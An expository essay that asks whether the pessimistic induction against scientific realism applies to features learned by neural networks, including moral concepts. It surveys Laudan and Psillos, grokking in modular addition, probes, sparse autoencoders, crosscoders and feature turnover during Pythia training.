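# Do neural networks discard their concepts as they improve? A pessimistic induction about learned moral concepts

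## The pessimistic induction and its version for neural networks

The pessimistic induction is an argument in the philosophy of science against scientific realism, which is roughly the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Many past theories made correct predictions and won wide acceptance, but scientists later rejected them as false. Proponents of the argument infer that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too.

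Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, raise a similar question. A network forms internal concepts as it learns to recognise images or continue a text, and some of those in current language models appear to correspond to moral notions. Earlier models were smaller or less capable but worked well enough in their time. If they relied on concepts that better models discarded, that might be a reason to distrust the concepts in current models, including the moral ones. No philosopher appears to have published this argument in full. The numbered version below combines parts of it from the debate over scientific realism and from recent philosophy of machine learning.

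### The no-miracles argument and Laudan's reply

The usual case for realism starts from the success of science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", a line that Laudan (1981) put at the head of his attack on realism, *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. According to this no-miracles argument, if scientific theories are approximately true and their central terms refer to real things, their predictions should come out right. The predictions do come out right, so the theories are probably approximately true and their terms probably refer. Successful predictions do not prove this conclusion, but realists claim they would be very hard to explain without it.

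Laudan granted that science succeeds. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of phenomena. He also held, as realists do, that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no genetic theory could be close to the truth, however well experiments had confirmed it.

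By these standards, Laudan argued, the history of science is full of successful theories that were not even approximately true. His examples include the crystalline spheres that supposedly carried the planets, the humours in medicine, a catastrophist geology built around a universal flood, and phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire. He also listed vital forces and spontaneous generation from the life sciences and, from physics, the effluvia of static electricity, circular inertia, the caloric (fluid) and vibratory theories of heat, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers. Laudan guessed that for every past success whose terms still seem to refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. He offered no count to support this ratio, although an induction from past cases depends on how common they were.

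The optical ether is Laudan's best case. Physicists in the early nineteenth century who took light to be a wave assumed that it needed a medium, so they supposed that an invisible ether filled space. They used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarization. Augustin Fresnel's theory also made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and experimenters found it. James Clerk Maxwell later remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Special relativity then dispensed with it. Nineteenth-century atomic theories were much less successful, even though atoms exist. A theory could therefore succeed without describing real things, or fail despite describing them.

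How much follows from such cases depends on how one reads the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* presents it as an induction from past failures to the conclusion that current theories may be false, or are likely to be. Optimists instead infer from past successes that current theories are approximately true. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos (1999) reconstructs the argument as a reductio, which supposes a claim in order to undermine it. If current successful theories are approximately true, then many past theories were not, since they described a world made of different things. But those past theories succeeded too, so a theory can succeed while being badly wrong. On this reading, Laudan shows only that the success of current theories is no good reason to believe them, not that they are false. Psillos replies that only the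 parts of a theory responsible for its success deserve belief, a position known as selective realism.

### What changes inside a network

Applying the argument to neural networks requires something in a network that corresponds to the ether. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training gradually changes the weights, or parameters, to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. When the network processes an input, its units take on values called activations, and the pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input.

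A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and can use, such as the presence of fur in a photograph or the language of a sentence. Networks often represent features as directions. The activations give the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the network represents the property as present.

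*Toy Models*, which *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses, speculatively defines features more strictly, as the properties to which a large enough network will reliably devote a single neuron. This would settle by definition whether features survive as networks improve, since any property that large networks did without would never have counted as a feature. Laudan objected to a similar move by realists who limited their claims to "mature" sciences and then defined a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old. Under the looser definition, whether features survive is an empirical question.

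One model can succeed another in several ways. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, so a series of checkpoints shows how a single network changes. Scale is a model's size in parameters, and researchers can train the same kind of model at several scales and compare them. A generation is a family of models that succeeds an earlier one, usually with a different architecture and training data as well as a different scale. Turnover is the replacement of features across checkpoints, scales or generations.

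A network literally loses a feature only between checkpoints. A larger model normally starts training from random weights and inherits nothing from the smaller one, so saying that it dropped a feature means only that it works without that feature. Physicists who gave up the ether knew the theory and had reasons for rejecting it. Training favours whatever improves performance, but it involves no such deliberation. An old feature's absence from a new model is therefore weaker evidence against that feature than the physicists' decision was against the ether.

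*Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) is the nearest published parallel. It compares how scientists revise concepts with how engineers revise features. Votsis wants each field to borrow methods from the other and draws no pessimistic conclusion. He uses "feature" mainly for the measurable variables that describe a model's data, so his remarks need some care when applied to directions inside a network.

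### A no-miracles argument for AI systems

Laudan was replying to an optimistic argument that has only recently been made about machine learning. Earlier, in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) saw the predictive success of neural networks as a challenge to realism, because the networks predict using numerical functions, without any claims about what exists. If prediction can succeed without such claims, success is weak evidence that anyone or anything has an accurate picture of the world.

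Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, defend a more optimistic view, which revises an argument that they and a co-author put forward in 2024. The 2024 argument concerns AI systems that scientists use for prediction. If such a system represents its target accurately, it will probably succeed. If it does not, it will probably fail. So a system that succeeds probably represents its target accurately. (Whether the conclusion follows also depends on how often systems of that kind succeed, which is a matter of probability theory.)

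The version for neural networks replaces "approximate truth" with "accurate representation" because a network contains no sentences that could be true. It could still represent things accurately or inaccurately, as a map can. According to the 2024 argument, this doesn't require anyone to intend the network's states to represent something. On the leading naturalistic theories of mind, brain states represent things through their causes and functions without anyone intending it, and network states could do the same. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) treats both whether and how such networks represent their targets as open to debate.

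The example in the 2024 argument is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, a contest that checks such predictions against structures found by experiment, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The system produces a hypothesis about the structure early in its processing and then refines it. If these hypotheses regularly violated the geometry of real molecules, the accuracy of the final predictions would be hard to explain.

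Even if this is right, it establishes less about individual features than one might hope. The 2024 argument claims only that the AI version is as good as the original, so an opponent of realism can accept the comparison and reject both. It also applies to a system as a whole. Urbain Le Verrier predicted the planet Neptune in 1846 by working backwards from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus. One of his assumptions was the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule about the distances of planets that is far from true, but the prediction still succeeded. A single feature inside a successful network might be similarly inaccurate, and the success of the whole would not reveal it.

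The 2026 version has a weaker conclusion. In the abstract of the AI & Humanity Lab talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, a proponent of the earlier argument admits two doubts about whether that argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and introduces "quasi-representations" in response. A quasi-representation is something that would count as a representation if it were also about something. For instance, a pattern inside a weather model might have everything that a representation of a storm requires except being about the storm. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel argue that predictive success supports the existence of quasi-representations, and they illustrate this with GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. This weaker conclusion is easier to defend, and even some opponents of realism can accept it, but it gives less support to the hope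 that a model's moral features are about morality.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, question the success that the inference starts from. Philosophers distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to a fact that was used in building it. Fresnel's bright spot impressed people because it was a prediction. To see which of the two networks do, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. The network scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

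Pizzochero and Ratti resist calling the second result a prediction, even though the network had never seen those images. They argue that what matters is how the patterns in a new input relate to the patterns on which training selected the model, and that most successful outputs therefore have a strong element of accommodation. If they are right, success in machine learning gives less support to the no-miracles argument than success in physics does. It also gives less support to the pessimist, because earlier models that succeeded with features now gone would mostly have succeeded in this less impressive way.

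### The argument in numbered steps

With these parts in place, the pessimistic induction for machine learning looks like this:

1. Earlier or smaller models succeeded at their tasks by using certain features. (Empirical.)
2. Later or larger models, which succeed at least as well, dropped many of those features. (Empirical.)
3. So success is weak evidence that a feature tracks something real. (Inferred from 1 and 2.)
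4. So the success of current models that use moral features is weak evidence that those features track something real. (Inferred from 3, on the further empirical assumption that current models have such features and use them.)

Step 1 requires a feature that contributed to the old model's success, because the loss of an idle feature would not bear on the link between success and accuracy. Step 2 depends on the word "many". A few striking cases would show only that useful features sometimes disappear, which hardly anyone would deny. The argument establishes that success is weak evidence in general only if disappearance is fairly common, and nobody has offered even a rough ratio like Laudan's for networks.

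The move to step 3 also assumes that a feature which better models do without probably was not tracking anything real. No experiment on networks can establish this on its own. A larger model might drop an accurate feature because it has room for a finer one. Step 4 then applies a lesson drawn mostly from other kinds of feature to moral features, and how similar the two are is a matter of judgement.

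"Success" and "real" are harder to define for morality. Pathologists can determine whether tissue is cancerous without consulting the network. For moral questions, the standard is usually what people judge to be right, so a model succeeds by agreeing with them. "Something real" in step 4 must therefore mean at least a stable pattern in human moral judgement. A feature could track that pattern accurately whether or not there are moral facts beyond it.

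### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

If a language model has a feature for cruelty and the numbered argument succeeds, one might conclude that later models will replace the feature, that it tracks nothing real, or that we aren't justified in trusting it. These are separate claims that need different evidence.

Replacement is a prediction about future networks, and a record of frequent turnover would support it directly. It matters in practice to anyone whose monitoring tool depends on one direction in one model. But it implies little about whether current networks' concepts are accurate. Votsis notes that physicists split the classical concept of mass into rest mass and relativistic mass, and astronomers removed the Sun and the Moon from the class of planets and added the Earth. We don't infer from these changes that the old concepts had no connection with the world.

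It is much harder to show that a feature tracks nothing real. Votsis doubts that features can be empty, as the concept of the ether was, because a feature is by definition measurable. He thinks they can still mistarget, which means measuring something other than what one intended. This applies reasonably well to directions inside a network, which are usually labelled by researchers. A direction labelled "cruelty" might respond to angry vocabulary, which is real but is not cruelty. Such an error may persist as models improve, because successive generations that learn from similar texts may all acquire the same misleading feature.

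On Psillos's reading, Laudan argued for a lack of justification, and the numbered argument goes no further. It would remove the model's good performance as a reason to trust the cruelty feature, but someone who had directly tested what the feature responds to would still have another reason to trust it.

### Dropped, rebuilt and kept

Whether there is a record of turnover depends on how one classifies each case. A feature is dropped if the later model no longer uses it and nothing else has taken over its role. It is rebuilt if its role survives in a different form, for example when several narrower features replace one broad feature. It is kept if it survives largely unchanged.

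The history of science has examples of each. Ptolemaic astronomers used the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion was supposed to look uniform, and Copernicus eliminated it. Psillos points out that the atom and the gene have survived several scientific revolutions. Caloric is an intermediate case, because scientists gave up the fluid but kept the relation between heat, pressure and volume. Defenders of caloric held that heating a body adds a fluid whose particles repel one another, which raises the pressure inside and makes the body expand. In the modern account, heating adds kinetic energy, so the body's own particles collide harder with its boundaries, which has the same effect on pressure and volume.

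Laudan lists caloric among the failures, while Votsis holds that the concept only seems empty and that later science preserved some truth in it. Caloric therefore counts for or against pessimism depending on whether one says it was dropped or rebuilt, and cases from neural networks will be open to the same dispute. A rebuilt feature supports the prediction that concepts will be replaced, but it gives hardly any support to the claim that the original tracked nothing real, since a better model still needed something to do the same job.

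## How to tell whether a feature was dropped, rebuilt or kept

These verdicts are easiest to apply to a network whose whole method researchers have worked out. The standard example is one that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and a sum that reaches P starts again from zero, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, taught this task to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They set P to 113, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

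### A network that replaced its own solution

The network was soon correct on every training pair but failed on other pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm behind the final performance. The network places each number a on a circle by converting it into cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency w equals 2πk/P, where k is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network then combines the two inputs according to these identities:

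cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, which is highest when c is correct:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

On the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so to add 10 + 3, the network places 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which puts it at 30°, or one o'clock. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, candidate 2 scores 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

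With 113 numbers, a single circle barely separates neighbours. At k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the number just above it 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding scores from several frequencies, which in the main model were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the number just above it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation to see how the output changes. The error grew much larger when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

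Similar ablations on checkpoints from throughout training showed three phases. For about 1,400 epochs the network memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it built the algorithm, although its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. By epoch 14,000 it had lost the memorised answers, a loss that Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in this last phase because the memorised answers had been adding noise to the algorithm's output.

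The network dropped its memorised answers rather than rebuilding them, because they responded to particular training pairs and the final network relies on nothing of that kind. The algorithm did take over their job of answering those pairs, but if that counted as rebuilding, no network could ever drop a useful feature while its performance held up. We therefore have to define a feature's role more narrowly, for example by which inputs it responds to and what it contributes to the output. The memorised answers are still a poor counterpart to the ether, because they gave no correct predictions beyond the training pairs.

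### One algorithm or several

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with P = 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the clock because it adds angles. The clock algorithm requires the network to multiply its inputs together, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the network used what they called the pizza algorithm.

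A pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For any given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. The pizza network's score is the clock network's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero for opposite numbers. Real pizza networks compensate by using several circles.

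Because of this factor, a pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means distance explains all the variation in the score and 1 means it explains none. They measured 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network, though both answered every question correctly. When the researchers let attention vary more, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Widening a network could therefore be enough to change its algorithm.

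McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one the sets share. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of P, as their theory predicts.

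The clock and the pizza may not be two distinct versions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the first layer of units after attention in a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. Both networks arranged the inputs on the same kind of flat disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similar results in hundreds of other networks and conclude that the clock as originally described does not occur naturally in practice.

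The distinction still seems useful for describing outputs. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' distance measure, well within the range for clocks. But the formulas overlap. In the same paper, each explains 81% of the variation in outputs generated from the other, so a fairly good fit to one does not rule out the other.

A more detailed description of the networks would list their frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the starting weights determine which of several competing frequencies comes to dominate each neuron during training. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may therefore end up with different frequencies, and someone who searched the second network for the first one's k = 14 feature might not find it. Both networks would still use sines and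 cosines, as does the image-generating network in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which does modular addition with images.

The same two networks can thus support all three verdicts, depending on the level of description. One network lacks the other's k = 14 feature (dropped), averages where the other multiplies (rebuilt), and narrows down candidates in the same way (kept). The dispute over caloric had this form too. The level should be chosen to suit the question, not to get a desired answer. For a monitoring tool that reads one direction, the most detailed level matters. When the question is whether a moral concept tracks anything real, it matters more which situations the concept responds to and how it affects the model's answers. If the description is so abstract that two networks match whenever they perform the same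 task, no feature will ever count as dropped.

### Probes and matched features

Nobody has a complete account of a large language model's algorithm, so researchers need tools to find its features. The simplest tool is a probe. To test whether a model represents harm, researchers collect sentences that people have labelled harmful or harmless and record the model's activations x for each. They then fit a direction u and a constant b so that u·x + b is positive for the harmful sentences and negative for the others. If this rule also sorts new sentences correctly, the property is readable from the activations. Repeating the procedure on successive checkpoints shows when the property becomes readable or stops being readable. But probes cannot reveal a discarded feature if nobody thought to label the property it represents.

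A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

Two autoencoders trained on different models have separate dictionaries, and some method has to pair up their features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention and instead updates a running state as it reads. They ran both models on a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every feature i in Pythia, they looked for the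 feature j in Mamba with the highest correlation:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ mean[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the strength of feature i on each token, μᵢ is its mean and σᵢ is its standard deviation. A score of 1 means the strengths of the two features rise and fall exactly together.

The average score was 0.74, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well features match when little or nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore added two baselines using different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and another Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. The comparison with Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect score, but 0.19 of that appears even when the language model is identical. Retraining the model accounts for roughly another 0.05 and changing the architecture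 for only 0.02, so most of the shortfall is not evidence of turnover.

The scores also depend on what a feature represents. Wang and colleagues found that near-perfect matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single token. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Features for moral concepts are presumably complex, so a moderate correlation between two models' features for cruelty would be weak evidence that the concept had changed.

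### Comparing directions

Correlation compares when features are active. One could also compare their directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This comparison makes sense within a single training run because each checkpoint starts from the units and weights of the one before, so the hundredth unit at one checkpoint is a slightly altered version of the hundredth unit at the previous one.

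Separately trained models have no such connection. The hundredth unit in one has no special relation to the hundredth in the other, even if the models are the same size. If they differ in size, their directions have different numbers of coordinates, so one cannot calculate the cosine between them.

Researchers then need to fit a map between the two spaces. They can run the same texts through both models and find the matrix M that minimises the sum of ‖Mx − y‖², where x and y are the two models' activations for the same token. M maps a direction u in the first model to Mu, which they can compare with any direction v in the second by taking the cosine between them. A flexible enough map can produce agreement by overfitting, so it should also work on texts not used to fit it, and unrelated features should match less well. Measures of similarity between whole representations don't pair up individual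 features, so they cannot show which feature changed.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several models or checkpoints. With two checkpoints, A and B, it combines both sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths fᵢ. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from those strengths, with a separate direction for each checkpoint, dᵢ(A) and dᵢ(B). It can therefore follow a feature whose direction changes, as most did early in Pythia's training according to Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. In its standard form, training minimises this loss:

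‖x(A) − x̂(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − x̂(B)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)

The first two terms measure the error in the reconstructions x̂. The last is a penalty on active features, with λ setting its weight, and it grows with the length of their directions. If a feature does nothing to help reconstruct checkpoint B, the penalty pushes the length of dᵢ(B) towards zero. This suggests a simple measure of where a feature is present, the relative decoder norm:

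‖dᵢ(B)‖ / (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖)

A value near 0 suggests that only A has the feature, a value near 1 that only B has it, and a value around 0.5 that both do.

A feature can be present without doing anything for a particular task, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, introduced a measure based on ablation. Their tasks ask a model to choose between a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as a verb that agrees with its subject and one that doesn't. They take the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, and see how much this difference rises when they set the feature to zero. The rise is the feature's indirect effect, or IE, and it is positive if the feature was helping. (In practice they estimate it from gradients, which is cheaper than removing every feature in turn.) The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

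|IE(B)| / (|IE(A)| + |IE(B)|)

If a feature's effect is 0.02 at A and 0.06 at B, the ratio is 0.75. Bayazit and colleagues compared only checkpoints from the same training run, so that differences in training data or tokenization could not explain the changes.

Judging whether a feature was dropped, rebuilt or kept also requires the raw effects, because the ratio leaves out their size and sign. Effects of 0.0002 and 0.0006 give the same 0.75 as much larger effects in the same proportion, although the feature hardly matters at either checkpoint. A feature that helped at A and did equal harm at B gets 0.5, the same as one that kept its role.

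### When turnover comes from the tool

The seed baseline can be much worse than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and varied only the seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Someone who mistook these dictionaries for those of two different models would report 70% turnover, even though the model had not changed.

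This does not necessarily contradict an average correlation of 0.81, because the share of features that match is a different measure from an average. The type of autoencoder also matters. Wang and colleagues used one that penalises the total strength of its features, and Paulo and Belrose found that kind more stable than the newer TopK kind, which keeps only the strongest features for each input. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that good performance does not guarantee reproducible features.

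A count of vanished features can exaggerate turnover if it ignores how much each feature contributed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a close match in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to have a match, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface forms. As a group, however, they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds but that the autoencoders had divided up differently.

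Dictionary size causes another problem, known as feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for cruelty where a larger one has separate features for cruelty to animals and cruelty to prisoners. If the larger dictionary comes from a later model, its finer distinctions might make it seem that the model rebuilt the concept. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words beginning with S might stop responding to "snake" because the feature for snakes now covers that information. The general feature then appears to have a gap, even though a probe could still read the first letter of "snake" from the model's activations.

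Crosscoders have problems too. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with a version trained further as a chat assistant. A standard crosscoder labelled some features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of those labels were unreliable.

One cause is complete shrinkage. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its direction there to zero. In a comparison of checkpoints, a feature that had only weakened could therefore look as if the model had dropped it.

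The other cause, latent decoupling, comes from how the penalty is calculated. Suppose a concept is active with strength 1 in both models and its direction has length 1 in each. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, incur the same penalty, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and one concept can show up as one feature that disappeared and another that emerged. Ge and colleagues argue that such splitting should be rare because it wastes space in the dictionary, and they observed it only occasionally, among very active features. Limited dictionary space evidently wasn't enough to keep splitting rare in the standard crosscoder for Gemma.

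Minder and Dumas tested each supposedly chat-only feature by measuring how much it could explain in the base model, both in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and in the error left over. A feature that is truly specific to the chat model should explain almost none of that error. They also trained a crosscoder with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of inputs and has no penalty on length. A shared feature takes up one of these limited places and a pair of separate features takes up two, so training favors sharing. This crosscoder mislabeled far fewer shared features as chat-only and found more features that were truly specific to the chat model.

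### Readable and used

Step 1 of the induction requires that a feature contributed to the model's success. A probe cannot establish this, because it can extract information from the model's activations that later layers never use. In Nanda and colleagues' main modular addition model, six frequencies were prominent where the numbers enter the network. A probe could have read all six equally well, but later layers made significant use of only five.

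Zhong and colleagues' pizza network represented numbers on six circles, three of which could produce 99.7% accuracy alone. The other three managed only 16.7%, although they were still visible in the representation. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these extra circles formed early in training to handle numbers on opposite sides of the main circles, and later lost most of their influence. If so, a series of probes during training would suggest that the network kept the extra circles, even though ablation would show that it had largely stopped using them.

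A probe can also miss a feature that the network uses. Most probes test for a single direction at one layer, so they may fail if later training moves the feature to another layer or encodes it along a curve.

Ablation is better evidence of use, but it can also mislead. Other parts of the network may compensate for the missing feature, which makes it look unnecessary. Setting a feature to zero may produce activations that never occur in normal operation, or disturb other features that share part of its direction. The resulting damage can make the feature look more important than it is.

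To show that a later model dropped a feature, researchers need to show by ablation that the earlier model used it, and then that the later model uses nothing that responds to similar inputs and has a similar effect. The second step is difficult because an imperfect tool may miss such a feature. Most of the errors described here make surviving features look dropped or rebuilt, so a naive count of turnover will tend to favour the pessimist.

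## Features that come and go while a language model trains

A network can lose a feature only within a single training run, so we might hope to find the clearest cases of turnover there. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The main models trained for 143,000 steps, processing about 2 million tokens and adjusting their weights once at each step. The developers published 154 checkpoints of each model, 11 of them from before step 1,000.

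### What fades and what lasts

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model. The researchers used 32 checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to step 143,000, and took 20 of them from the first 10,000 steps to follow the early changes closely.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed in the random network before training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points. Ge and colleagues found the same two phases in two more Pythia-160M models with different seeds and, with small differences, in a GPT-2 model.

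A network with random weights cannot predict text, so the features present at initialisation contributed to no success at the start, even though their later decay looks like large-scale turnover. They mostly respond to particular tokens, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about which token it is reading. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders for random transformers often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained ones. So a feature can have a recognisable meaning without the network having learned it.

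Including the untrained network can also inflate a count of lost features. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia's output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features decayed early, but when they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%. This result is for the output matrix, not the middle layers, but it shows how much a turnover rate can depend on which checkpoint the count starts from.

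Emergent features mostly lasted. In Pythia-160M, the only model for which Ge and colleagues report lifetimes, most were present in more than 60% of the snapshots. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would appear in only 21 of the 32 snapshots, or 66%, so to pass 60% it could be missing from at most one snapshot after it formed. A feature counted as present when its direction had a length above 0.3. Ge and colleagues checked this measure with probes and found that the longer the direction, the more accurately a probe could tell when the feature was active (the average correlation between length and probe error was −0.87).

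New features often built on older ones. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features, which respond to a token because of the one before it, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence begins to repeat, appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If a text has mentioned "Ada Byron" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction feature activates on the second "Ada" and helps to predict "Byron". The network can do this only if it has recorded that "Byron" came right after "Ada" the first time, which is previous-token information. Here the later feature depends on the earlier one and gives no reason to discard it.

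Some features did replace others. Ge and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. One marked compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk". The other two marked the ends of such phrases, one more accurately than the other.

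### Features that change direction

Features can also last while their directions change. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that most emergent features had directions before step 1,000 that were nearly at right angles to their directions afterwards. Two random directions in the model's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 (1/√768), so knowing a feature's old direction would barely help to predict its new one. After that step, the directions rotated more slowly and stayed recognisably similar until the end of training.

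Emergent features hardly exist before step 1,000, so much of this early turn may be the features forming. The slower drift is harder to classify. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the training of Pythia-410M with a series of sparse autoencoders, each starting from the previous one's weights. They judged a feature's meaning by the texts that activated it most. The features' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training.

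Is a feature that responds to the same inputs in a new direction kept or rebuilt? A direction means nothing apart from the rest of the network. Suppose training applies the same rotation Q to every activation x, and also to the direction u along which later layers read a feature. The later layers then receive

(Qx)·(Qu) = x·u

which is the number they received before. The network behaves identically, even if u now lies at right angles to its old position. Comparing each feature only with its own past cannot tell such a shared rotation from a real rearrangement.

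There is some evidence of rearrangement. Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the space each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²

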